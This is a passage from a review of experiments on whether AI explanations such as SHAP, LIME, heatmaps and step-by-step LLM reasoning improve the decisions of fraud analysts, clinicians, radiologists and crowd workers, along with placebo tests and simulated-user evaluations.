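None of the explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. But SHAP made decisions 16 seconds slower (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter 14 seconds slower (p = 0.03). LIME's 6-second slowdown could easily be chance. LIME had the highest accuracy of any arm but also the highest regret. A company that chose by accuracy would therefore have picked the method with the worst financial result, although the differences in regret may be chance too.

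Amarasinghe's team had expected explanations to save time by drawing attention to the most relevant details. They concluded that the explanations instead gave analysts more to read but no useful information.

### Placebo explanations

People may do better with an explanation because they pay more attention or feel reassured that a reason exists, rather than because of what it says. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

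Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. No one in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four out of ten chose it in each of the other two groups, one of which saw real explanations and the other empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". These two groups also reported about the same level of trust. The groups were very small, but Eiband and colleagues made a good case for comparing explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation.

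Amarasinghe's team used two kinds of placebo. The random explanations listed six of the model's inputs, chosen at random. They looked plausible because most of the inputs relate to fraud. The irrelevant explanations listed true but useless facts, such as the last digits of the card number or whether the address included "ave". The team assigned the red and green colours at random, and mixed the two kinds of explanation so that analysts would not see one absurd explanation after another.

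Regret was 9.0% with random reasons and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, much the same as with the real methods. But when shown irrelevant reasons, analysts caught only 29.9% of frauds, compared with 49.3% when they saw only the score. The frauds they missed were probably fairly small orders, because regret would have been about 11% if all orders had been worth the same.

Decisions took longer with SHAP than with random reasons (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe's team suggest that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the random ones, which came last. A simpler answer is that analysts escalated more often with SHAP, which added penalties to their times. Without the penalties, they spent about 48 seconds on an order with SHAP and 49 with random reasons, so they do not seem to have got any faster at dealing with the explanations.

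A placebo test can detect when explanations contain useful content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to Mechanical Turk workers with an assistant that recommended moves. Some participants read empty reasons, such as "This move is the most advantageous", while others read informative ones, such as that a move attacked the king and rook at once. Participants found both kinds equally satisfying, but those who read the informative ones did better on later puzzles. The informative explanations taught them a skill they lacked, whereas the fraud analysts already knew their job.

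### What the analysts said

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information they had. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. They gave the information a high rating for 54% of orders with the score alone, and for 60% to 68% with explanations. But they didn't make better decisions or escalate fewer orders with explanations than with the score alone.

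The analysts recognised that the placebo explanations were bad. Their confidence fell back to about the level of the score alone, and they rated the quality of the information below that of the order details alone, even though those details were still on the screen. Eiband and colleagues' participants had trusted placebo explanations about as much as real ones, so the analysts' expertise may have helped them tell the difference. But neither recognising a bad explanation nor receiving a plausible one changed how well they did the task.

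The interviews help explain why. One analyst found explanations useful for deciding where to look, but took them seriously only if they consistently matched the analyst's own experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, which made the work faster. The third read them carefully and checked them against the order, but expected to speed up if they proved trustworthy over time. Averaging across the three analysts combines someone who ignored many of the explanations with someone who verified them.

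The team thought that analysts might not take the time to verify explanations outside the experiment, in which case the slowdown would be smaller in their normal work. They recommend reminding participants to treat the cases like any others. One analyst also found the experiment much less stressful than the job because there were fewer orders to review in the time available.

The analysts wanted explanations that they could easily check against the rest of the order or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for past orders. One asked for all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling, which would save time without a new explanation method.

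They also described a limit of the new metric, Percent Dollar Regret. It is much closer to the merchant's interests than accuracy is, but a single set of weights cannot represent all the situations analysts work in. Managers regularly tell analysts what to prioritise, and the priorities depend on the client and the season. On Black Friday, for instance, speed may matter more than usual. Some analysts also specialise in expensive orders or in particular regions.

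### Whether the experiments contradict each other

Amarasinghe's team describe their conclusion as "drastically different" from that of the 2021 experiment. They mistakenly write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the difference was not significant. The mistake is easy to make because the 2021 paper's abstract mentions the improvement without saying this. The two experiments agree on the main question, since neither found that explanations significantly improved the decisions of analysts who could already see the score.

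Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) misread the result in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Quality Without Usefulness*, cites the 2021 experiment as showing that LIME and SHAP led to lower accuracy than the order details alone. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower, but that difference was not significant either.

What the experiments do disagree about is the score. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in the follow-up. Amarasinghe's team point to the fraud rate as one possible reason, and a rough calculation can test part of that idea. Suppose the analysts in 2021 had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud and equal order values:

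| 2021 experiment, recalculated | Accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 77% | 12% |
| Details and score | 72% | 14% |
| With explanations | 78% to 81% | 12% |

The score would still have looked harmful, and explanations would still have seemed to undo the harm. The new fraud rate and metric therefore cannot explain the reversal just by weighting the errors differently. The analysts' decisions changed. With the score alone, they caught 49% of frauds in the follow-up, up from 25% in 2021, and declined fewer good orders.

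The realistic mix of orders may have helped the analysts because it matched what they were used to. They had also had more practice. Another possibility is that the 2021 score-only result was a fluke, since that arm had only 200 orders. All three analysts reviewed the same orders in about an eighth of cases, and in the score-only arm they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Because the team changed so many things at once, nobody can tell which of these explanations is right. The follow-up is more realistic, but it is weaker evidence that any particular design change alters the result.

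### How far the findings reach

The biggest limitation is that only three analysts took part. They were all that were available for this merchant, and they could spare only a few hours a week. One was much faster than the others, but the slowdowns with SHAP and TreeInterpreter remained after the team's statistical model allowed for differences between the three. The model could not show how a fourth analyst would behave, though, and the interviews suggest that people use explanations in quite different ways.

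Even 500 orders per arm is a small sample for studying fraud, because only about 75 orders in each arm were fraudulent. Analysts caught about 37 frauds with the score alone and about 29 with each explanation method. A gap of eight in either direction could be chance, so the finding of no significant difference does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The 2021 experiment had a similar weakness. Jesus and colleagues sized its explanation arms to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a gain of 7 or 8 points.

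The significance level of 0.10 creates the opposite risk. If explanations had no effect, about one comparison in ten would still appear significant, and the follow-up made dozens of comparisons. The effect of the score on decision time (p = 0.0001) is very unlikely to be a false alarm. The slowdowns with SHAP and TreeInterpreter are reasonably convincing, but results with a p-value of 0.08, such as the slowdown with irrelevant reasons, are only suggestive.

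All the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the time saved with the score. Practice does not easily explain why they slowed down with explanations, because it should have made them faster by then. Order may also have affected the ratings, which rose as the experiment went on. In 2021 the analysts rated LIME worst for speed, but in the follow-up they were most confident with it. The questions were different, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a method based on such ratings.

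The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions. In their normal work, they get regular performance reviews and see examples of their mistakes, which might teach them when to follow an explanation. Amarasinghe's team suggest giving analysts a training period and a review with each method, and measuring only their later decisions.

Both experiments tested only one type of explanation, a list of attributions, mostly on borderline orders. Explanations may be clearer when a score is very high or very low, as in programmes that help only the people at greatest risk. Counterfactuals, similar past cases or a readable model might also have worked better. In their article for AIhub, Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar, two members of the follow-up team, conclude that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". That conclusion is much broader than tests of three attribution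 methods with one merchant can support.

Chen and Talwalkar propose designing help for a specific task. They wanted to help conference organisers match submitted papers with suitable reviewers, but tested the idea on a simpler task, in which stand-ins for the organisers matched a summary with the right article. People made worse decisions with highlights from general explanation methods than with the matching model's score alone. They made better decisions with a purpose-built tool that highlighted passages in the articles similar to the summary, which gave them relevant information about the task without explaining the model.

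Newer fraud tools often use a language model to turn attributions into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one that a financial institution uses to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts told its developers that SHAP charts were slow to interpret and that written summaries helped them form a first impression more quickly. This feedback is encouraging, but it did not come from a trial, and the analysts in the follow-up also felt more confident with explanations that did not improve their decisions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) notes that evaluations of such tools mostly leave out tests with people. The developers of one tool ran it on 500 credit-card fraud investigations and checked its evidence and logic, but did not compare it with human analysts.

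## Trials and field observations with clinicians and other professionals

Much of the other evidence from professionals comes from medicine, where researchers have recruited dozens or hundreds of participants instead of three. Explanations improved decisions in some of these experiments and made little or no difference in others. One well-known early study could not measure the effect of explanations because everyone who saw the model's prediction also saw the explanation.

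### Predicting low oxygen during surgery

Anaesthesiologists can see a drop in a patient's blood oxygen on a monitor, but they find it hard to predict one. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) described Prescience, a system that estimates the risk of hypoxaemia, which they defined as an oxygen saturation of 92% or less. They built and tested it with records of about 53,000 procedures at two hospitals. Before an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that hypoxaemia will occur at any point during surgery, and once surgery is under way it estimates the risk for the next five minutes.

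Two of the researchers had introduced SHAP, and Prescience's explanations are also feature attributions, given as multipliers of the odds. In one example, a normal pulse lowers the patient's odds of hypoxaemia, while shallow breathing and a high body mass index raise them. Multiplying all the factors (0.75 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 1.2) gives 2.4 times the normal odds.

Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations in a web browser and estimated each patient's risk. They did this for 198 patients before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor saw Prescience's estimate and explanation for about half of the cases, and only the patient's data for the rest. The results are AUCs of the kind that rates predictions, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

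| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with estimate and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoxaemia at any point in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Hypoxaemia in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with Prescience, but its estimates alone could account for the whole improvement. A doctor who ignored the explanations and copied the estimates would have scored 0.83 on the first task, higher than the 0.76 that the doctors achieved. The study had no group of doctors who saw only the estimates, so its results can't show whether the explanations helped or did harm. The explanations would have added 0.06 if such a group had scored 0.70, but taken away 0.04 if it had scored 0.80.

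Lundberg and colleagues noticed that when doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Explanations might have discouraged these departures by showing that the estimate had a sensible basis, or encouraged them by drawing attention to a factor the doctors thought unimportant.

The experiment also did not test whether explanations help doctors choose a treatment, which was the researchers' main reason for wanting them. An anaesthesiologist can correct shallow breathing but not a patient's age, so it matters which one is raising the risk. Participants estimated risks but did not say what they would do about them.

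Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. A year later, the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team planned to refine Prescience further before it could go into operating rooms. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that machine learning models that predict complications around surgery remain largely unadopted at the bedside.

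Researchers can add the missing comparison without recruiting more participants. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose each insulin dose three times: unaided, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with an explanation too. The explanation always came last, so a clinician who improved at that step may just have had more time to think. To test whether clinicians would believe explanations blindly, the researchers secretly replaced the real explanation with a faulty one in ten cases, by shuffling the inputs and their contributions. These faulty explanations gave clinicians the same extra time to think but no useful content, like the placebos in the fraud experiment.

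### Heatmaps on medical images

Senoner and colleagues, who ran the factory experiment with circuit boards, included the missing comparison in their experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. As in the factory, everyone saw an AI's score, and a random half also saw a heatmap.

Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without, a gain of 4.7 points (p = 0.01). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from classifying healthy patients more accurately. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without, as calculated from the figures above. That is about four fewer false alarms among the 43 healthy patients. Radiologists took no longer to decide with heatmaps than without.

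The heatmaps seem to have worked mainly by reassuring radiologists. Those who saw them accepted 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% among those who didn't. They were no better at catching its mistakes, overruling 50.8% of its wrong predictions compared with 57.7% in the group without heatmaps. The AI was wrong on only about five X-rays, so this difference may well be due to chance. But an explanation that makes people more willing to agree with an AI could be dangerous if the AI is often wrong.

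Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this danger directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them vignettes (written case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray for each patient. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

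The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with an AI's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of those six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

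| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions alone | Change in accuracy, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps might have been useless or moderately helpful. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

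The heatmaps did contain a clue, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use it, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age might have been easier to act on, but the trial did not test one.

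The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues provide good evidence that heatmaps alone are not an adequate safeguard against a biased model.

With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the predictions, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap widely. Senoner and colleagues seem to refer to this result when they discuss an earlier study with a gain of 1.5 points. They suggest that the gain may have been smaller than in their own experiments because seeing biased models made participants trust the AI less.

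Another experiment found almost no benefit from marking the image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous was an experiment with 118 non-experts.

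### Written reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients from a published series of teaching cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

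| What radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | 30 | 65% for the first choice, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

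Radiologists were 7.2 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.04). Part of this gain may come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right on one more of the 20 cases. When Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the correctness of each diagnosis and explanation, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were about 94% accurate with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the plain diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. They note that this restriction also removes the cases where AI support mattered most.

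The researchers believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, while those who saw a list of five diagnoses accepted a wrong first choice in 63% to 80%, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. However, radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis accepted wrong answers just as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, in 25% to 31% of cases. These results are better evidence against showing a list than for the idea that reasoning exposes errors.

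The step-by-step format averaged 189 words, three times as many as the plain diagnosis, and went through the findings in the case, so it gave radiologists a second opinion about the patient as well as an account of the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its decision. Radiologists could benefit from an unfaithful explanation if what it said about the patient was right.

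### Matching papers to reviewers

Scientific conferences have to find suitable reviewers for each paper. Usually a program scores each candidate by how similar their past publications are to the paper, and an organiser chooses from the top candidates. In a survey of organisers of past conferences on language processing, 20% found these scores "not very useful or not useful at all".

In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting parts of the text helps people match documents. Chen and Talwalkar described this experiment alongside the fraud study in their AIhub article. An expert on peer review helped to design it, and 271 Prolific workers stood in for the organisers. They matched a summary of a news story with one of three articles. Everyone saw a similarity score for each article, so the experiment isolates the effect of the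 highlights.

Twelve of the 16 questions were hard. The three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, and the highest-scoring article was the right one just a third of the time.

| Highlights | Correct answers on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

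SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered an article's similarity score. On the hard questions the score was a poor guide, so highlighting the words behind it did not help much either. In one example about a volcano in Chile, only the right article mentioned that river levels had risen, and SHAP did not make this detail stand out. The best-performing tool, which the researchers designed for the task, matched each sentence of the summary to the most similar sentences in every article. It also cut the average time for a hard question from 42 seconds to 33, while the summarising program raised it to 49.

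Most participants in every group that saw highlights found them helpful, including those whose accuracy suffered. On the four easy questions, where the answer with the highest score was always right, all the groups did slightly worse than if they had followed the scores.

The experiment is good evidence that SHAP can do harm on this kind of task, but it is weaker evidence about real conferences. A conference organiser knows the field and perhaps the candidates, and scientific papers are longer than news stories. Kim and colleagues recommend their task as a first test for promising methods, and Chen and Talwalkar wrote that they planned to move to more realistic peer review settings.

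### Separating explanations from advice

Five of the experiments with professionals compared an AI's advice with and without an explanation on a medical or manufacturing task:

| Participants | Task | Explanation | Gain in accuracy from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers | Find defects in circuit boards | Heatmap | 7.7 points |
| 113 radiologists | Find lung lesions | Heatmap | 4.7 points |
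| 457 hospital clinicians | Diagnose respiratory failure | Heatmap | 1.5 points with a standard model, 2.3 with a biased one (not significant) |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Read brain scans | Saliency map | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| 101 radiologists | Diagnose teaching cases | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points |

The first two rows use balanced accuracy and the rest use ordinary accuracy or the share of correct diagnoses, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Performance did not fall in any row, which is more encouraging than the results with fraud analysts.

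The largest gain came on a task where people could check the explanation at a glance. A worker can look at the spot a heatmap marks on a circuit board and see whether a part is missing. With heatmaps, 73.1% of the workers outperformed the AI alone. A heatmap on the X-ray of someone in respiratory failure is harder to check, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results. Kim and colleagues' best tool also directed people to text they could verify themselves. Explanations plausibly help more when people can check them, but the studies differ in many other ways, and the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from saliency maps, which also marked places on an image.

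Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found less benefit from explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled studies that allowed comparisons between people working alone, people given an AI's predictions, and people given both predictions and explanations. People did better with an explained AI than alone, but adding explanations to the predictions had no effect on performance. The missing group in the anaesthesia study, doctors shown only the predictions, might therefore have done about as well as the doctors who saw explanations.

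*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about classification tasks. Decision support from explainable AI improved performance, but the explanations were "not the decisive driver". The type of explanation seemed to matter very little, and the effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias. The abstract of the journal version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), reports 4,589 participants in total.

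Explanations can help or hurt even when their average effect is about zero. Kim and colleagues' participants scored 11 points lower on hard questions with SHAP, while the factory workers scored almost 8 points higher with heatmaps. Pooling results like these would hide both effects. But someone who adds a standard explanation to a new system without testing it has little reason to expect better decisions.

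### Professionals compared with crowd workers

Only the factory experiment gave professionals and crowd workers the same task and explanations, and heatmaps helped both groups by similar amounts. Other comparisons between the two groups are much less reliable. SHAP made Prolific workers worse at matching news stories and did not significantly change fraud analysts' decisions, but there is no way to tell whether expertise or the task explains the difference.

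Professional experience doesn't always protect people from bad AI advice. The factory workers overruled most of the AI's errors even without heatmaps, but biased models reduced the accuracy of the practicing clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study by 11 percentage points. Respiratory failure is hard to diagnose, as the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73% suggests, so they may often have been too unsure of their own opinion to reject the AI's. Whether an expert can catch an error probably depends on the difficulty of the case as well as the expert's training.

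Professionals' opinions of explanations are not much more reliable than crowd workers' opinions. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found the three formats about equally helpful, although they were almost 10 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. Similarly, the Prolific workers praised highlights that misled them, and the fraud analysts were more confident in decisions that were no better.

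None of these trials included loan officers, lawyers or social workers, so they provide no evidence about whether results from crowd workers would carry over to those jobs. In such work, the right answer may take years to emerge or may never be known. For example, a child welfare agency that decides not to investigate a family may not find out whether it should have.

### How realistic the trials were

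All of these trials used recorded cases, and none of the decisions affected a patient or a product. The anaesthesiologists watched data from real operations in the order it had occurred, but could not intervene. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases in a survey. The matching experiment was further from real work because it used substitutes for both the documents and the people.

The factory experiment came closest to normal conditions. Senoner and colleagues ran it on site with the available staff of one shift, who received their usual pay and used an interface modelled on their own inspection system. But the workers inspected images from a prepared set, and approving a defective board did not send it to a customer. In both this experiment and the radiologist experiment, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, which is more than the participants would usually see. Everyone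 in each experiment saw the same images, so the higher rate probably did not cause the difference between the groups, but it could have affected the size of that difference.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers decided in advance what the explanation was for. The participants had to classify an image, name a disease or estimate a risk. Experiments of this kind cannot show whether people at work would use explanations for something else.

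### Explanations at work

*Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes lessons from bringing explanations to two workplaces. The MIT team developed Sibyl, a system that combines a model's predictions with explanations and other information. They used it first in child welfare, with staff who screen calls about children who may be at risk, and then with a wind power company. They prefer the term "usable ML" to "explainable AI" because people may need more than an explanation to use a model.

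In child welfare, the team had hoped to design the system directly with the call screeners, but the screeners had little time and, lacking experience with machine learning, found it hard to say what would help. Social scientists who understood both the models and the agency's work organised the conversations. Zytek and colleagues call such people "bridges" and think more organisations are starting to hire them.

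At the wind power company, a model uses about 1,400 features, such as temperatures and vibrations, to predict when a turbine's brake pad will fail. Sending technicians up a turbine is expensive and can be dangerous. A monitoring team examines each warning and writes a summary, for example that the model predicts a brake pad will fail because the brake's temperature has risen. An operations team reads the summary and decides what to do. It may alert staff at the wind farm, who may call in a contractor.

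The explanation therefore has to work for several groups, and its first readers use it to persuade or inform others. A trial in which one person reads an explanation and decides alone would not test this.

The staff also asked to see similar turbines from the past and what had happened to them, and they wanted to understand what generally leads to failures so that they could make long-term improvements. A researcher might not have thought of either need. An experiment that scored only decisions about individual warnings would not measure whether an explanation helped with long-term improvements.

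Sibyl also ranks the inputs by their overall importance to the model. Zytek and colleagues included this ranking because research on deployed systems by Bhatt and colleagues suggested that it was among the most popular types of explanation. The company's staff found the ranking incomplete and asked for a version that also showed whether each input raised or lowered the risk.

Zytek and colleagues argue that formal user studies cannot capture the full complexity of real decisions and often require people to take part outside working hours. They planned instead to introduce Sibyl, track measures that the company already cared about for one to three months, and compare them with similar periods in the past. They considered three measures:

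| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total time that turbines are out of action | Closest to the company's goal | Many other things affect it |
| Brake pad failures compared with inspections | Reflects the benefit of good decisions | Only about one failure a month |
| Share of warnings that the operations team investigates further | Easy to track in a short period | Does not show whether the investigation was needed |

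At a rate of one failure a month, there would be about three failures in a three-month trial. Even if Sibyl prevented half of all failures, the reduction could easily be mistaken for chance. Zytek and colleagues therefore leaned towards measuring the share of warnings that were investigated. But that share would also rise if explanations made false alarms more convincing, so the company would have to record what each investigation found.

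Changes in the weather or the condition of the turbines could also distort the comparison with past periods, though the team planned to choose periods with similar conditions. If the predictions and explanations are introduced together, the comparison measures their combined effect, as the anaesthesia study did. Live work is more realistic than a replay, but it still needs a group that sees only the predictions to isolate the effect of the explanations.

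### What doctors and teachers would do with an explanation

Interviews can cover a wider range of uses than a single deployment. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026), nine doctors and five computer science teachers imagined using an AI at work. The doctors' system recommended drug doses for a hospital patient, and the teachers' system assigned pupils to courses. In interviews averaging 72 minutes, the participants looked at a static picture of the interface and described what they would do.

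The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action. Only two of the 12 kinds of information concern how the model gets from its inputs to its output: which variables it used, and how different inputs would have changed the result. These correspond roughly to feature attributions and counterfactuals. The other ten include the source of the data, the qualifications of the people who built the system, the experiences of other users, and how to get help.

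Participants most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. They wanted to check the recommendation against these sources, whether or not the model had used them. One doctor wanted to know the price of each drug to judge whether the patient could afford it. Another wanted to know who had rejected a recommendation before, because a pain specialist's rejection would matter more than a junior doctor's. Fidelity scores do not measure whether an explanation includes any of this information.

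Most of the actions were changes in what somebody thought. Across the interviews, the researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, such as recognising another option, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system. One doctor struggled to name an action and eventually said, "I think I would trust the application more." Many of the actions involved other people. For example, a doctor might call a pharmacist, or a teacher might discuss a decision with a parent.

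Mansi and colleagues count greater trust as an action. It could influence what a doctor does next, but it is not necessarily an improvement. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw biased models would have made better diagnoses if they had trusted the models less. Interviews without a correct answer or a comparison group cannot show whether trust helps or harms.

Participants were also describing what they intended to do, since they had no working system and no patient or pupil to deal with. A doctor who says in an interview that they would check the guidelines might not do so at the end of a long shift. The picture of the interface probably influenced the answers too. It included a search bar for research papers and professional standards, which may be one reason participants mentioned such references so often.

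Participants in the interviews did not distinguish between the model, the explanation and the rest of the interface. They called all of it "the system", which is a problem for any study that asks people about explanations. If a social worker complains that the system does not fit the way an agency investigates cases, a developer may adjust the model when the problem is that the screen offers no way to share a decision with a colleague. Ratings in trials may be misunderstood in the same way, because a participant who gives "the explanation" a high score might be thinking of the prediction or the layout.

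Findings like these are most useful for deciding what to test. For instance, since the doctors wanted guidelines, researchers could randomly assign doctors to see the AI's recommended dose alone, with the relevant guideline, or with a feature attribution. They could then count how many doctors prescribe correctly when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

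## Simulated users as a cheaper stand-in

Adding one more explanation method to the follow-up fraud experiment would have meant reviewing another 500 orders. Analysts spent about 48 seconds on each order with SHAP, so this would have taken almost seven hours of work from three people who could spare only a few hours a week. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, point out that most studies therefore test a few popular methods with default settings. There are many alternatives; Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a survey that found over 100 formulas for properties of explanations. Several teams have tried to narrow the choice by testing explanations on simulated users first.

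### Training an algorithm to do the user's task

SimEvals, a method from Chen and colleagues, replaces the study participant with a machine learning algorithm separate from the model being explained. Researchers first turn the planned study into a dataset. Each example pairs what a participant would see, such as a case and its explanation, with the correct answer to the question the participant would be asked. The researchers train the algorithm on some examples, test it on new ones, and repeat this for each explanation method. If the algorithm does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation may lack information that the task requires.

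In one task, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, with an importance score for each measurement, and had to say whether the price would rise if the item were longer. SHAP is poorly suited to this question because it compares each input with the average. In the earlier school example, SHAP would give a pupil's reading score of 50, against an average of 60, a contribution of −0.5 × −10, or +5, even though a higher reading score lowers the risk. LIME's weights come closer to showing the effect of a change, because LIME tests altered copies of the case.

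Chen and colleagues gave the task to algorithms trained on 1,000 examples and to 80 Mechanical Turk workers in four groups of 20. They also tested a GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each input.

| Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME clearly helped both the algorithm and the people, but the differences among the other three groups of people could be due to chance. The algorithm's accuracy was also far from the people's, so Chen and colleagues advise against treating it as a forecast of human performance or relying on small differences between methods.

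A second task, finding an error in a model's training data, gave a similar result. The algorithm was right every time with SHAP or a GAM but only 76% of the time with LIME. Workers scored 67%, 64% and 48% respectively. The simulation also helped decide how many cases to show people. With SHAP, the algorithm's accuracy rose from 63% when it saw one case at a time to 84% with ten and 99.8% with 100.

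Pilot studies with people revealed problems that the simulation could not. Participants struggled when furniture had three or more measurements, so the researchers used two. The instructions originally said that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price, and several people took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price. The algorithm received only numbers, so the wording of the instructions could not affect its results.

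### Searching for useful properties

A result that favours LIME for furniture prices does not show which method to choose for another task. Nofshin and colleagues' system, XAIsim2real, therefore compares properties of explanations instead of named methods. They studied faithfulness, sparsity (using few inputs) and robustness (also called stability). For each property or combination of properties, they generated attributions that had it and were otherwise as faithful as possible.

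The simulated user was a decision tree that applied at most two tests to each case. The researchers rounded its numbers, as a person might, and trained it on only ten examples. One version could use only the two largest attributions, to imitate someone with limited attention. They ran 18 combinations of task, AI and simulated user, chose four that showed clear differences between explanations, and tested those in a study with people.

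| Task | Explanations that worked best in simulation |
|---|---|
| Check whether the AI used a forbidden input | Faithful |
| Say whether a score would rise or fall after a change | Robust |
| Predict the AI's output | Faithful or sparse |
| Predict the AI's output with limited attention | Sparse |

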